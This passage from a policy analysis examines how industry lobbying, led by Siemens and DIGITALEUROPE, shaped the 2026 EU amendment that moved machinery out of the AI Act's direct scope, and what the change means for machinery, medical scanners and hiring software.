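Busch had more success with the AI Act than with the Data Act. His main complaint was what industry calls double regulation, where a product must meet both the AI Act and an older safety law for the same risk. The Star reports that at the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, he said the EU was treating industrial AI like consumer applications and adding oversight where sectors already had their own rules. Three months later, the EU removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act.

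### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists product-safety laws in two groups. Section A originally contained twelve, among them the laws on machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Section B contained the laws on cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways, among others. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

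For Section A products, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply on top of the safety law, so the maker of a medical scanner has to meet both. For Section B products, almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The EU has to write matching requirements into the sector's own law, and the manufacturer then follows that law alone. Siemens' trains have been in Section B from the start, so Busch was asking for factory equipment to be treated the same way.

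### The industry case

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association behind the Data Act letter that Busch and Klein had signed, wanted to move every Section A law into Section B. On 9 April it explained why in *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics of the idea.

According to the association, the two sets of rules overlap substantially but use different definitions. Medical device law already requires risk management, clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale, and the Machinery Regulation covers risk assessment and reliability. But the Machinery Regulation defines a safety component differently from the AI Act, and medical device law uses "risk" in another sense. Manufacturers would have to comply with both sets of rules, even where duties are redundant. In a joint letter that March, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and other associations warned that overlapping paperwork could delay the certification of new products.

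Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the safety law, and the AI requirements form part of that assessment. DIGITALEUROPE therefore overstates the problem when it claims that a manufacturer must run two procedures that "cannot be merged into one", and it describes the rule correctly later in the same paper. Manufacturers would still have to meet two overlapping sets of requirements, but doing so in one procedure is a smaller burden than running two.

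Its practical complaints are stronger. An outside body can check the AI requirements only if the authorities have confirmed that it is competent, and only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to apply for designation under the AI Act. Some safety laws let manufacturers certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The AI Act keeps this option only for manufacturers that also apply standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. A company used to certifying its own products could therefore have to pay for an outside assessment just because the AI standards were late.

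Klein's objection was broader. In 2024 he had argued that the EU should regulate the outcomes of AI, not the technology. The AI Act already partly does this by classifying systems according to their use, so the same model can be high-risk when it ranks job applicants and free of duties when it filters spam. But the duties concern how a company builds, documents and supervises a system, and they apply whether or not it harms anyone. A law limited to outcomes would spare careful companies this work, but it would mostly take effect after a machine injured a worker or a program wrongly rejected an applicant.

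### The case against splitting the Act

On 11 March 2026 nine organisations, including the inspection company DEKRA, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, published an open letter, *Offener Brief* (2026), against moving products into Section B. The signatories predicted more bureaucracy, because the EU would have to write separate AI requirements for many laws, with different standards, timetables and test procedures and no guarantee of when it would finish. A company like Siemens, which sells many kinds of product, could then face several versions of the AI rules. The signatories accepted that the Act needed simplifying, but wanted the Commission to do it through guidelines on how the laws fit together.

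They also doubted that there was much duplication to remove. The laws on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment contain no specific AI requirements. The signatories wrote that even the laws on machinery and medical devices, which cover some aspects of software, leave out data governance and transparency. TÜV AI.Lab, one of the nine, had found AI-specific requirements in only one of the twelve Section A laws.

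DIGITALEUROPE replied that this count reflects the law before the move, and that the EU would add the missing requirements afterwards. That answer is fair if the EU adds them promptly. The TIC Council, another body representing testing companies, warned of a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE expected almost no extra delay, because the Commission could add the requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that is faster than sending each safety law back through Parliament and Council. The AI standards were late, which is a reason to doubt DIGITALEUROPE's estimate.

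Both sides had money at stake, since testing companies earn fees from outside assessments, as DIGITALEUROPE pointed out, and manufacturers pay them. But groups with no such income also objected. The German trade union confederation DGB wrote to the labour minister on 23 March that people working alongside machines would lose protection. In April, the European hospital federation HOPE published the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which groups representing consumers, doctors and hospitals joined testing bodies in asking the negotiators to preserve the Act's scope. Consumer and children's groups made the same request on 5 May in BEUC's letter of the same title (2026).

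The legislators eventually endorsed both positions in the recitals of the amending law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the AI Act complements the product-safety laws "without duplicating them" and, five recitals later, that applying the Act together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, links the proposal to delays in publishing standards and appointing national authorities. The proposal would postpone the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment by up to 16 months but leave machinery in Section A. In February, DIGITALEUROPE noted in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that the Commission had separately proposed moving medical devices to Section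 B, and asked it to do the same for comparable products.

Parliament went much further than the Commission. On 26 March 2026 it adopted a negotiating position that would have moved all of Section A into Section B. Opponents said most member states were neutral or against the idea.

Germany's government sided with industry. On 19 April Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in Hannover that it would push for "extricating industrial AI from the current, overly restrictive straitjacket" of EU rules. Busch's warning about where Siemens would spend its €1 billion for industrial AI appeared the next day. Busch also said that the Commission's proposals were too limited to ease the burden much, and that he could not explain to shareholders why he was investing in a place where he was "being held back".

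Negotiators met on 28 April and gave up after 12 hours. According to Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, the talks failed because some governments and members of Parliament insisted on exempting industries that already had their own safety rules. The failure was risky for companies because, without an agreement, the Annex III duties would have begun on 2 August as planned. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of Parliament, complained that European companies that had done "their homework" now faced regulatory chaos.

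Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after another nine hours of talks. It moved machinery to Section B and left the other eleven laws in Section A. CCIA, the lobby group that had called for a pause the previous June, said the EU should have gone further. Kai Zenner, an adviser to German MEP Axel Voss, called the changes positive but "minor steps" in the IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, the Council also approved it, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

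### A robot arm, a medical scanner and hiring software

The amendment affects products very differently, as three examples show.

| Product | AI duties originally in | AI duties now in | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with an AI safety stop | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI medical scanner | AI Act | AI Act | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
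| Hiring software | AI Act | AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

Only the rules for machinery, such as a robot arm, were rewritten. An AI system that stops the arm when someone comes too close can still count as high-risk, but the AI Act's duties no longer bind the manufacturer directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and keep protection at a consistent level. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) accordingly describes that regulation as the primary framework for such systems. The manufacturer will have one law to follow, though the requirements may turn out much the same.

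The law obliges the Commission to add these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, although the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the Commission as "empowered" to add them. This answers much of the critics' objection that nobody could know when the new rules would arrive. But if the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's duties will not apply in the meantime.

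The DGB had a point about workers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform staff before using a high-risk AI system at work. This EU-wide duty no longer applies to the robot arm, and the Commission does not have to carry it over into the Machinery Regulation. National labour law may require something similar.

The scanner has so far received only a one-year delay. But by 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can be excused from the equivalent AI duty. Koever (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the consumer organisation BEUC fears this gives the Commission a back door to further deregulation. Under the final text, however, the exemptions may not reduce the overall level of protection, and either Parliament or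 the Council can block them.

The amendment is also meant to ease the shortage of assessment bodies. Bodies already approved for medical devices may, under certain conditions, check the AI requirements for 18 months before they need a separate designation. According to the recitals, that period ends in January 2028, half a year before the obligations for the scanner begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers that certify early. If the separate proposal on medical devices became law, the scanner would move to Section B, like the robot arm.

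Providers of hiring software of the kind SAP sells got a 16-month delay, a shorter version of the pause that the Champions letter had requested. No product-safety law in Annex I covers such software, so double regulation was never a problem for it. The delay does not change the providers' duties. A system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, but a supplier that keeps developing its software cannot rely on this exemption for long.

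Much of Siemens' industrial AI may benefit more from the new definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as automation, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that only predicts stoppages in a packaging machine should therefore fall outside the high-risk class. The legislators conceded that the old definition was unclear and risked covering too many systems. That admission supports Busch's complaint that the Act was poorly suited to industry, although companies will still have to judge which failures could hurt someone.

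### Siemens' part in the machinery change

Reuters (2026) reported that the EU excluded machinery after calls from businesses such as Siemens and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. But Parliament had adopted a broader exemption in March, before Busch made his investment threat. BSA, a software industry group, co-signed a joint statement supporting Parliament's version, and DIGITALEUROPE had also argued for it.

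The German government probably mattered more than any single company. Agence Europe describes the machinery exemption as a response to a key German demand, and Germany has a vote in the Council. Siemens may well have influenced that demand, since Merz and Busch made nearly the same argument in Hannover within a day of each other. The exemption also suits Germany's large machinery industry, whereas the associations failed to get the rest of Section A moved.

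Critics have also objected to the Commission's appointment of Siemens' chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as an adviser. But the appointment is a poor explanation for the machinery change, because the Commission's proposal did not include that change and, according to DIGITALEUROPE, parts of the Commission opposed moving Section A.

### Whether the AI Act held Europe back

Busch's July 2025 claim that the AI Act was a key reason for Europe's lag depends on companies having held back because of duties that had not yet taken effect. Some may have, since a manufacturer designing a machine in 2025 might not sell it until after the high-risk duties began. The legislators acknowledged some early harm when they amended the Act, writing that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But this shows only that the Act was burdensome to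 prepare for, a much weaker claim than Busch's.

His €1 billion warning is the most concrete evidence that the rules drive investment away, but Siemens had other reasons to invest abroad. In August 2026, trend reported that the company was benefiting from strong demand linked to AI data centres, especially in the United States. All About Industries cites an analysis by the research firm Forrester that described China as central to Siemens' AI strategy and a testing ground for its industrial AI. Regulation may have influenced where the money went, but the figure alone cannot show how much.

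The rules also did not stop Busch from promoting Germany as a place to invest. Fortune (2025) reported that about a week after the 2025 interview, he and Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, presented an initiative by more than 60 companies to bring at least €100 billion in new projects to the country. The initiative was not specifically about AI, so it is only weak evidence against his claim.

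The Siemens chief renewed his criticism in August 2026, after the machinery change. In an interview published on 23 November, Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), he still called overregulation the biggest obstacle, especially at European level. But his specific demands now repeated Siemens's earlier ones about product data and trade secrets. None concerned the AI Act, which suggests that the amendment had dealt with at least part of his complaint.

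In the same interview, Busch also blamed public anxiety about technology and the differing laws of 27 countries, and he wanted Germany to reform its labour and energy markets. Given these other causes, the AI Act is unlikely to have been a key reason for Europe's lag before most of it applied. Busch was more optimistic about industrial AI than his April warning implied, saying it would not need much public money because German companies would develop it themselves using data they already had. A week later, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft EU strategy for industrial AI and called for concrete measures to carry it out.
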